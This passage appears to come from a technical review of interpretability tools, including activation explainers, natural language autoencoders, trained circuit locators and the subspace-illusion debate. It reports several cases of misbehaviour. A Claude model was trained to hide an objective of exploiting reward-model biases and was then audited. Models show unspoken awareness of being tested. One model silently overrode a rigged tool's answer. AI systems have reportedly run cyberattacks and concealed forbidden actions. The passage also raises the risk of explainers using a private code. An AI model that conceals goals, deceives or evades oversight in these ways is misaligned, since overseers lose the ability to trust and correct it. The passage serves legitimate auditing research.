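The decoder is a copy of the target model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) with a small set of added weights. It receives the list and a question, but not the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the list to the answer. The two first train together on 48-token passages of web text. The target model reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder passes on concepts from the activations at tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16. The encoder's weights are then frozen, and the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target model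 has inferred about its user, such as marital status.

Training covered 78 such attributes, and the test used two others, gender and age. With at least 36 million tokens of web text, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA model that could read the full activations. Using the list instead of the full activations therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on this test, but more on some harder tasks. Replacing the encoder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder gave poor results. Beyond about 100 million tokens, more data hardly made the concepts easier to interpret.

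A researcher can use the list to check an answer. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder cites legal liability. Concepts that an automatic system had labelled in terms of liability are active, which makes the decoder's answer worth investigating, though an active concept may not be a cause of the refusal. Other lists are harder to use. In one example, the decoder has to say which gender the target model assumes for a user who asks about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts have labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", and a reader who didn't already know the answer might not connect these men's names to the user's assumed gender.

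A short list of concepts also doesn't rule out reconstruction of the input. There are about 2 to the power of 196 ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, far more than the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, so the choice of concepts could in principle identify the exact token. On the other hand, each concept is a direction at layer 15, so a researcher could take the direction of an active concept and test it with a swap. This makes it the only one of the three explainer designs that also proposes something like a subspace.

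### Natural Language Autoencoders

Learning to answer questions requires at least some examples with known answers, and for most activations nobody knows what the right answer is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoid this by judging a description on whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two models:

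1. The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. It receives the activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description z of less than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z and outputs a vector AR(z).

Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

Loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

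The reconstructor can learn by gradient descent, but the verbalizer uses reinforcement learning instead because its output is discrete words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and earns a higher reward for those that give a better reconstruction.

Success is measured by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. If that average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Before reinforcement learning, both models train on another Claude model's summaries of the text, which gives a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

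The loss doesn't require the description z to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, writing quality declined steadily during training.

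The verbalizer could also repeat the input text, since a model that knows what the target model read can easily rebuild the vector. The descriptions sometimes quote the input, but they can't copy all of it, because the activations come from texts longer than 500 tokens. On five tests for known information, such as a user's occupation, the descriptions became more informative with training, though one score rose only from 83% to 86%. These tests don't settle the objection because, according to the paper, a language model that could read the original text would do well on all of them.

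Better evidence comes from editing a description and checking whether the target model's behaviour changes. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the target model's activation at that token. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". However, this could just show that a vector made from text about mice makes the word "mouse" more likely.

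A second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The researchers changed one token in the description, so that it described even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructed vectors. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. The description therefore contained information that can influence the choice of number, at least after the reconstructor turns it back into a vector.

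### Invented details and silent failures

NLAs produce made-up details at a substantial rate, and more training doesn't lower it. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA produced the false claim that the text mentioned a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most false claims are at least related to the text, and claims about its general theme are more often true than claims about names or quotations.

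Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose two checks. One is to run the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text and give more weight to claims that recur, since these are more often true. The other is to delete a claim from the description and see how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims worsens it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results are too noisy to show whether any one claim is true. The researchers could also test both checks only on claims about the input text, which a researcher can verify by reading it. The interesting claims are about what the target model has inferred or is planning, and nobody knows whether repetition is as good a sign of truth for those.

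A third fix combines two of the designs by training a verbalizer to answer questions. The resulting oracles did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 trained only on the questions. A first stage that takes less compute, in which the model learns to reproduce the tokens just before an activation, was often as good. But on one test, models with a lot of this training produced attempted reconstructions of the preceding text instead of answering the question, which is a clear example of the reconstruction objection.

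A question-answering oracle, however good, gets a hint from the question. For example, asking whether the target model represented the user as a Russian speaker suggests that it did. The NLA receives no question, so if it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence. However, its description may leave out what the researcher wanted to know.

In work on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its written output. A rate of 5% is close to the noise, since the method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. More convincingly, the rate rose when the researchers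 steered the model towards awareness of a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic never raised the rate.

Yet on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model remarked on being tested in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. Part of the reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the model's remark, though the concept was almost certainly represented nearby. The NLA's rates are also uncalibrated, so a rate of 20% on one evaluation doesn't mean that the model put the chance of a test at 20%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the rates only to compare one condition with another.

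### An audit without the training data

A more practical test is whether explainers help someone work out why a model misbehaves. The test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models (the models that score a language model's answers during training). They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause, which is that the model had learned that these were biases of reward models.

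Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. They had features for single biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects those biases. A description in words can express an idea that has no entry in a fixed dictionary of features.

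When an agent could search only the first stage of the training data, which contains the invented study, it found the documents almost immediately and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

The verbalizer might have mentioned the Oxford study regardless of the activation, because it began as a copy of the misaligned model and so had the study in its own weights. However, one result suggests that the activation does matter. Although all the NLAs started from the same misaligned model, descriptions from those trained two thirds of the way through the layers mentioned single biases but not reward models, while descriptions from the one trained just before the midpoint mentioned both. This result also weakens the case for doing without locations. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a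 feature for reward-model bias there, and the same tool would have missed the root cause at the later layer.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

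One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and an explainer can offer an answer within hours of the incident, without a complete account of the network.

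Some researchers still hold to the more ambitious aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly, and that they misread the classic evidence for neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as the one for cat faces and cars. If that is right, the full approach may be more practical than either laboratory assumed, since it would not need a second model to untangle the network first.

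Anthropic still wants to study mechanisms, both to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour and to do basic research on how models think and generalize. A description is only a first step towards finding a root cause. In one test before the release of Opus 4.6, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and reported that number. Deception also came up in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubted that it had planned to deceive. To test whether the model had relied on its earlier answer, they used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. The graphs showed that the final answer drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the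 one the model had computed before it called the tool.

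## Whether a trained searcher is cheaper, and how far it scales

The total cost of locating concepts with a second model has four parts:

- training the second model
- applying it to each new concept
- running the target model to check the predicted location
- obtaining labelled cases, such as prompts with known answers or networks with known circuits

After about 230 concepts, HyperTransport had saved as much computation as its training took, but it steers image generators at places fixed in advance. The published figures for models that predict where to look come from HyperDAS and MechRL, and they are much less favourable.

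### HyperDAS takes more compute and less memory

Sun and colleagues measured training compute for one attribute, the country a city is in. HyperDAS uses 468,923 teraFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations) per epoch, or pass through the training data. MDAS, the competing per-case method, uses 193,833, so HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much compute per epoch.

Training HyperDAS on more attributes may not reduce its compute relative to MDAS, even though a single attribute is its worst case because there is nothing to share. Each attribute adds about 21,000 training examples on average, and every example requires running both Llama 3 and the hypernetwork. If HyperDAS still uses 2.4 times as much compute per example, training it on all the attributes takes 2.4 times as much compute as fitting MDAS to each of them. Sun and colleagues do not report the total. HyperDAS could still use less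 compute than MDAS if it needed fewer examples per attribute, or if it worked on attributes it had never seen, but they tested neither.

The comparison favours MDAS in one way, because the researcher specifies which token to use. If the right token were unknown and MDAS had to be trained at three candidates, it would take 581,499 teraFLOPs per epoch, more than HyperDAS. But a researcher could probably rule out a bad candidate well before training ended.

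HyperDAS does better on memory when there are many attributes. Llama 3 itself takes up 16 GB. HyperDAS adds 52 GB however many attributes it covers, while MDAS adds 4.1 GB for each one. For 23 attributes, Sun and colleagues calculate a total of 68 GB for HyperDAS and 110.3 GB for MDAS. HyperDAS needs less memory from 13 attributes on (52 / 4.1 ≈ 12.7). But this assumes that all the MDAS subspaces are in memory together. Training them one at a time takes only about 20 GB.

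Both methods need the same amount of labelling because they train on the same examples. For a city's country, the training set has 7,925 examples in which the swap should change the answer and 8,250 in which it should not. A locator that worked on new attributes would also avoid this labelling.

### MechRL needs about a hundred behaviours to break even

Khadka measures compute in forward passes through GPT-2 small. MechRL's own network is small, so nearly all the compute goes into running GPT-2 after each cut to measure faithfulness. Applying MechRL and checking its result therefore use the same forward passes.

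Training took 1,200 iterations of 512 actions each, or about 600,000 passes. Using the trained policy on one behaviour takes 17 attempts of around 150 actions each, or about 2,500 passes. A warm start (80 more training iterations on the new behaviour) adds about 40,000 passes.

ACDC, run on the same graph, took between 3,401 passes (acronyms) and 19,940 (Python documentation), with an average of 8,262 over ten behaviours. That is well below one pass for each of the 32,000 edges, presumably because ACDC can skip the edges into a component once it has deleted all the edges out of it. The policy averaged 2,475 passes on the same ten. By the formula T/(c − s), zero-shot use breaks even after

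600,000 / (8,262 − 2,475) ≈ 104 behaviours

ACDC needed fewer passes for the seven behaviours absent from training, 6,626 on average, which raises the break-even point to about 144 behaviours. Khadka's study used 19 behaviours in total, and he does not claim a saving in total compute.

The estimate depends on how many ACDC runs the reported pass counts cover. Khadka ran ACDC at three thresholds and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9, but does not state whether the counts include all three runs. If they include only one, the full procedure could take up to three times as many passes, and MechRL would break even after about 27 behaviours.

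Making the policy faster to use would help only to a limited extent. Even if the faithfulness predictor that Khadka proposes replaced every run of GPT-2 during use, MechRL would need 600,000 / 8,262 ≈ 73 behaviours to break even, not counting the predictor's own training.

With warm starts, MechRL takes about 43,000 passes for each new behaviour, more than twice as many as any ACDC search. Its total therefore stays above ACDC's, and the gap grows with each additional behaviour.

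These calculations treat the circuits as equally good, which they are not. The table shows the number of edges in the circuits for the seven new behaviours. The EAP-IG column gives the size of the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.9 when Khadka selected edges by their gradient scores.

| Behaviour | ACDC passes | ACDC edges | EAP-IG edges | MechRL edges, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
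| Gendered pronoun | 4,155 | 67 | 100 | 628 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6,590 | 163 | 700 | 480 |
| Acronyms | 3,401 | 103 | 100 | 491 |
| Simple syllogism | 7,682 | 108 | none within 3,000 | 1,175 |
| Opposite syllogism | 9,782 | 155 | 2,000 | 779 |
| Country and capital | 5,171 | 113 | 3,000 | 753 |
| Multiple choice | 9,599 | 217 | 2,000 | 819 |

MechRL's zero-shot circuits are 3 to 11 times the size of ACDC's, and on the last four behaviours they also miss the faithfulness target of 0.9. ACDC misses that target only on country and capital, where its best circuit reaches 0.72 and MechRL's reaches 0.84.

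### Where gradient scores fail

EAP-IG takes so few passes that Khadka counts the compute for selecting edges as zero. About 100 edges were enough for pronouns, acronyms and completing a range of years. EAP-IG does badly on behaviours that seem to depend on many edges with small effects. Indirect object identification took 1,000 edges and Python documentation took 2,000.

Changing what the gradients measure did not fix this. When Khadka scored edges by their effect on the logit difference, EAP-IG failed to reach 0.9 within 3,000 edges on the simple syllogism and on capitals. When he scored them by KL divergence, it succeeded on capitals but failed on Python documentation and still failed on the simple syllogism.

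For GPT-2 small, it is therefore sensible to try EAP-IG first, check the faithfulness of its top hundred edges, and run ACDC only if they are not enough. The three behaviours that EAP-IG handles well are also the three on which ACDC needs the fewest passes. ACDC averages about 10,100 passes on the other seven, so a policy used only on these harder behaviours would break even after about 79 of them. But those seven include all four behaviours on which the zero-shot circuits fell short.

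### Larger target models

The compute ACDC needs grows with the number of edges, while MechRL's depends mostly on how many actions it takes. Llama-3.1-8B has about 50 times as many edges as GPT-2 small. If ACDC needed 50 times as many passes on Llama and MechRL could keep its present settings, MechRL's total compute, including training, would no longer exceed ACDC's by the second behaviour.

Nobody has trained MechRL on a model that large, though, and the right comparison would be with gradient methods and mask learning, not ACDC. These methods score all the edges together, so a larger graph does not by itself require more passes. Arora and colleagues needed only a few thousand passes per task for MAttr on Llama-3.1-8B.

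Mask learning had already scaled to models with more than 8 billion parameters. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) trained a mask with one weight per edge. Each component then receives its own mixture of earlier outputs instead of a shared residual stream, so Edge Pruning stores all the earlier outputs and adds them up separately for each component, which takes a lot of memory. CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, required 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

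Bhaskar and colleagues used it to study how CodeLlama evaluates Boolean expressions, such as "True and not False". They found one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with solved examples. Each matched the full model's performance with about 0.04% of the edges, or roughly 1,550. MechRL's limit of 3,000 candidates would be large enough for circuits of that size if the prefilter ranked the right edges near the top. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, so one search could plausibly help with the next, at least when only the prompt format differs.

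Boundless DAS was an early attempt to scale up the search for subspaces, and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied it to the language model Alpaca. Sun and colleagues count it among the methods that still require an exhaustive search over layers and tokens.

The next table gives the largest target model on which researchers have tested each method.

| Method | Reused across concepts or tasks | Output | Largest target model |
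|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | No | Edges | GPT-2 small (0.1 billion parameters) |
| MDAS | No | Subspace | Llama 3 (8 billion) |
| EAP-IG and MAttr | No | Edges or components | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
| Edge Pruning | No | Edges | CodeLlama (13 billion) |
| GCL | Yes | Edges | Semi-synthetic transformers with up to 1,520 edges |
| MechRL | Yes | Edges | GPT-2 small (0.1 billion) |
| HyperDAS | Only for attributes in its training | Tokens and subspace | Llama 3 (8 billion) |
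| HyperSteer | Yes | Steering vector | Gemma-2 (9 billion) |
| OmniLens | Yes | Predicted words | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) |
| Natural language autoencoders | Yes | Description | Claude Opus 4.6 (size not published) |

The trained circuit finders are furthest behind in scale. The largest model MechRL has handled is GPT-2 small, while Edge Pruning has worked on a model more than 100 times that size. The reusable methods tested on the largest models read or steer activations without predicting a location.

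### Reading a model with 70 billion parameters

OmniLens, from *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026), shares work across concepts in a different way. A lens is a small trained map that turns the activation at one place in the network into a prediction of the next word. The researchers train a separate lens for each place, using the target model's final prediction as the correct answer, so they can train on any text without labeling it. Each lens can then be used for any concept that appears in the predicted words.

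An ordinary trained lens multiplies the activation, a vector of length d, by a d × d matrix. OmniLens restricts that matrix to the form

L = I + (α/r) BA

where I is the identity matrix, B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed number. For d = 4,096 and r = 64, this means training about 0.5 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. The restriction lets Pettyjohn and colleagues cover six kinds of place in every layer of Llama-3.3-70B with 482 lenses. With full matrices, the lenses together would be nearly half the size of the model. They also ran eight training steps on a version of Llama with 405 billion parameters, using 96 A100 GPUs. That is enough to show that the training runs at this size, but far too few steps to produce useful lenses.

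Language models often fail at questions that require two facts in a row, such as the capital of the country where someone was born. An earlier remedy adds the missing intermediate fact to the residual stream at some layer. In one experiment, Pettyjohn and colleagues used the lenses to choose that layer. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer gave 82% of the improvement possible at the best layer, compared with 66% for always using the last layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 61% and 34%. These results are for a deliberately strong intervention, but they suggest that a trained reader can narrow the search over layers that HyperDAS leaves to the researcher.

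Another experiment shows why the target model still has to be run to check the result. Pettyjohn and colleagues looked for toxic words in the lens predictions at six kinds of place in an 8-billion-parameter model, then tried to reduce toxicity by altering the activations there. The rankings of these places by toxicity detected and by toxicity reduced had a correlation of −0.43, which could easily be chance with only six items. But altering activations reduced toxicity the most at the MLPs' outputs, where the lenses detected the least. At the MLPs' inputs, where the lenses detected a lot, the same kind of change made the model more toxic, so a researcher who relied on the lenses alone would have picked the wrong place.

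### Labelling every neuron once

If single neurons had clear meanings, a researcher could label them all once and look up concepts afterwards, without training a locator. Cammarata argues that modern language models come close to this. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (probably a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, a project he started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

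He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper. He also acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one job. Together, these limits make the evidence weak for a claim about the largest models. A catalogue of neurons would also cover only part of the search, because it would list what each neuron responds to but not which neurons produced a particular answer.

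### What the hardness proofs rule out

Neither ACDC nor a trained policy guarantees the smallest possible circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that no fast method can guarantee this for many versions of the problem. They study multilayer perceptrons and treat each neuron as a unit. In one version, given a network, an input and a number u, the task is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that on its own gives the same output for that input as the full network.

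Checking whether a proposed circuit matches the network on one input takes a single run, but a network with 100 neurons has about 17 trillion sets of ten neurons to check. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding such a circuit is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem is harder still, because checking even one candidate may require trying them all. Searching for neurons to patch, instead of neurons that work alone, is also hard. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty.

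Under standard assumptions like P ≠ NP, Adolfi and colleagues rule out several kinds of fast approximation for finding the smallest circuit. No fast algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit's size, or get proportionally as close to it as the user likes given more computing time. Allowing an algorithm to fail on a few cases, or to be right only with high probability, doesn't help either.

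A trained locator is subject to the same limits because running a neural network is a fast algorithm, so no amount of training will produce one that finds the smallest circuit in every network. But the proofs cover every possible setting of the weights, including settings that no training would produce. Trained networks might have regularities that make their circuits easier to find, and a locator trained on many circuits could learn to use those regularities. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

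The results also do not rule out a fast algorithm whose circuits are never more than, say, ten times the smallest size. They leave open the case where a circuit only has to come close to the network's output, as when Khadka accepts a faithfulness of 0.9. Adolfi and colleagues leave this case to future work.

Some easier goals are provably feasible. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary for doing so. For example, a researcher could delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the result may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC's suitability for this easier problem explains both why it works as well as it does and why its results vary so much between tasks and settings. Another feasible goal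 is to find the neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another, which is close to what Cammarata's catalogue would require.

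## Whether the second model finds the concept or produces the effect itself

A search that takes less compute is useful only if it returns the right location. Apart from a penalty that keeps its token pairings sparse, HyperDAS learns only from whether Llama 3 gives the wanted answer after a swap. It can therefore do well by finding any change that makes Llama 3 answer "France". But a location holds the country only if, in ordinary runs with no swap, Llama 3 writes the country there and its later layers read it from there. If a change works when these conditions don't hold, HyperDAS has steered Llama 3 without finding where it represents the country.

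### A network that suppresses one digit

In *Network Controll Through Symbiosis*, Razgar and Kozuki (2025) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and froze its weights. They then trained a second network half its size, SymbioteNet, to make the classifier fail on one chosen digit. SymbioteNet takes the classifier's weights as input and inhibits neurons in every layer except the first and last. Its loss rewards mistakes on the chosen digit and penalises mistakes on the others.

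On new images, the classifier no longer recognised a single 3. Razgar and Kozuki say "the only reasonable deduction" is that SymbioteNet has learned the classifier's features and circuits. They argue that SymbioteNet is too small to memorise the digits, and that it spreads its inhibition across the layers.

A simpler explanation is that SymbioteNet lowers the classifier's score for "3" on every image. Suppose an image of a 3 scores 9 for "3" and 4 for "8", while an image of an 8 scores 2 for "3" and 7 for "8". Subtracting 6 from every score for "3" changes the first answer to "8" and leaves the second correct. The classifier can still recognize the other digits, since that doesn't require a high score for "3". A very small network could learn this rule without finding the neurons that detect the curves of a 3.

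A useful control would repeat the experiment on a classifier with only its output layer trained, leaving the middle layers with their random initial weights. Such a classifier can still tell many digits apart, but its middle layers have learned no circuits. If SymbioteNet suppressed 3s equally well there, its success on the original classifier would not be evidence that it had found learned circuits. Positive evidence would require a classifier with a known circuit for 3, so that one could compare the inhibited neurons with those in the circuit. Razgar and Kozuki report neither control.

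### Where HyperDAS reads and where it writes

HyperDAS has less freedom than SymbioteNet because its swaps only insert values that Llama 3 computed itself, on another prompt. Even so, some of its choices are strange. Sun and colleagues recorded which pair of tokens received the largest weight for each city example at layers 7, 15 and 29. In the counterfactual prompt, from which HyperDAS reads the new value, it consistently chose a token of the city's name. In the base prompt, to which it writes, the choice depended on the layer:

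- At layer 7, it often chose seemingly random tokens or the marker that begins every text.
- At layer 15, it chose the city's name.
- At layer 29, it often chose punctuation, such as the opening brace in a prompt written in JSON (a data format).

HyperDAS also tends to read and write at different tokens within a name. For cities whose names have three tokens, it reads from the last token in at least 95% of cases but usually writes to the second-last.

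Some of these places can't be where Llama 3 represents the country. A token's vector can't reflect later tokens, so in an ordinary run the vectors at the opening marker and at a brace before the name contain nothing about Vienna. The vector at the second-last token of a name reflects only part of the name. HyperDAS may write to such places merely because the vectors there can affect later tokens.

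Other choices may be noise, because the count includes the top-weighted pair for every example, even if the swap barely affects the answer. By layer 29, information about the country has probably reached the end of the prompt, which Sun and colleagues hide from HyperDAS to block a shortcut. HyperDAS may then have no good token left to choose.

The other reading is that HyperDAS has discovered where information can be inserted. If a swap at a punctuation mark reliably produces "France" on new prompts, Llama 3's later layers must be able to read a country from that position, which is useful to know for anybody who wants to edit the model's answers. Sun and colleagues go further and describe the punctuation as "previously unknown to store attributes". That is possible for tokens after the city's name, since attention heads could have copied the country there.

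Using the punctuation as a source would test whether it stores the country. If a comma after "Paris" does, copying its vector into a prompt about Vienna should produce "France". HyperDAS preferred the city's name as its source at all three layers. This is more consistent with HyperDAS inserting the country at the punctuation than with finding it stored there, although the punctuation may also store the country and be a worse source than the name.

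The symmetric version of HyperDAS, which treats both prompts alike, favours the last token of the name for both reading and writing. It scores lower on average than the asymmetric version, but about 86% of the gap comes from verbs, where the Cause score falls from 93.0 to 42.3. On cities, where Sun and colleagues recorded the mismatch, its Disentangle score is 83.9, slightly above the asymmetric version's 82.4. The lower average therefore doesn't clearly show that HyperDAS needs the mismatch. For cities, the second-last token seems to be just one of several places where a swap works.

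### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap can open a pathway that the target model doesn't normally use. A swap along a direction works only if the activations differ along it between the two prompts and changing them affects the output. A direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated parts, a disconnected part that differs between prompts but has no effect on the output and a dormant part that could affect the output but doesn't normally vary.

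Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first hidden unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Now take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two, and swap along it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

h_new = (1, 0, 1) + ½(5 − 1)(1, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 1), so y = 2×2 + 1 = 5

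The output is 5, as if the swap had replaced the input, but the unit that carries the input still has its old value. Swapping only one of the first two units would leave the output at 1.

The hidden neurons of a transformer's MLP have many disconnected directions. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these neurons per layer, and a matrix maps their activations to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore can't affect anything later.

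Makelov and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. They searched at the last token, both in the MLP neurons of layer 8 and in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that these MLP neurons matter little for this task. The table shows what percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each swap removed. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the intended effect.

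| What the swap replaces | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from all later components, so there they removed the part that the name mover heads can't read.)

In the residual stream, the three swaps have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole vector slightly favours the right name. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, since the test used new names and sentence templates. Searching for a 100-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction made little difference. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction that worked, with an even stronger effect,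 which nothing the MLP had learned could explain.

They expect the same in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The signal passes into the MLP's neurons, where some disconnected directions will reflect it, and there is always some combination of neurons that writes what the later component reads.

Makelov and colleagues also use the illusion to explain why a small change to an MLP's weights can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the edited layer doesn't seem to store the fact. They show that such an edit is often nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, which can work through a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

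### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as discoveries about how a network distributes information.

Wu and colleagues begin with the copying network, where everybody agrees that the third hidden unit is a genuine location. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Without that part, a swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test meant to expose illusions. They conclude that, in general, the inputs determine the directions in which activations vary, and these need not avoid the disconnected ones.

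However, the figure of 1.8 depends on using what remains of the genuine direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap within the subspace that this remainder spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and so looks better than the genuine one. Neither version of the test identifies the genuine direction in the copying network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions of the MLP matter, and there the results of swapping the whole vector and of using random weights support the same conclusion.

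Another objection is that DAS didn't find anything in the MLP. The swap there changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues got about 4% and 70% when they repeated the experiment, and they interpret the 4% as correctly showing that the MLP does not hold the information. They warn that the logit difference can be misleading. For example, a fall in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the difference without changing the answer.

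GPT-2 is far from that borderline case. Its average logit difference of 3.5 means odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7% of that difference lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size together would change the answer. A researcher who used only their measure could well have mistaken the MLP for a location of the concept, and would have avoided this mistake by also requiring the answer to change.

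The third objection concerns their experiments on facts, in which DAS learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to force one fixed answer, so many different directions can succeed, and none of them has to work for other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. This advice matters for HyperDAS too, because most of the entities in its test set were also in its training set.

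### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if a swap need not be linear. Sutter and colleagues replace the rotation in DAS with any invertible function φ:

1. Apply φ to the activations from both prompts.
2. Overwrite some coordinates of φ(h_base) with those of φ(h_cf).
3. Apply the inverse, φ⁻¹, to get an activation that the target model can continue from.

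The researcher compares the results with an algorithm, meaning a hypothesis about the steps the target model takes, such as "work out the order of the names, then output the one that isn't repeated". The algorithm fits perfectly if every swap changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

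- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinates, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, since each input produces a different activation, φ can recover the input and calculate any variable from it. Since some activation produces each possible output, φ⁻¹ can return one that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires. The function φ then performs the computation attributed to the network, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

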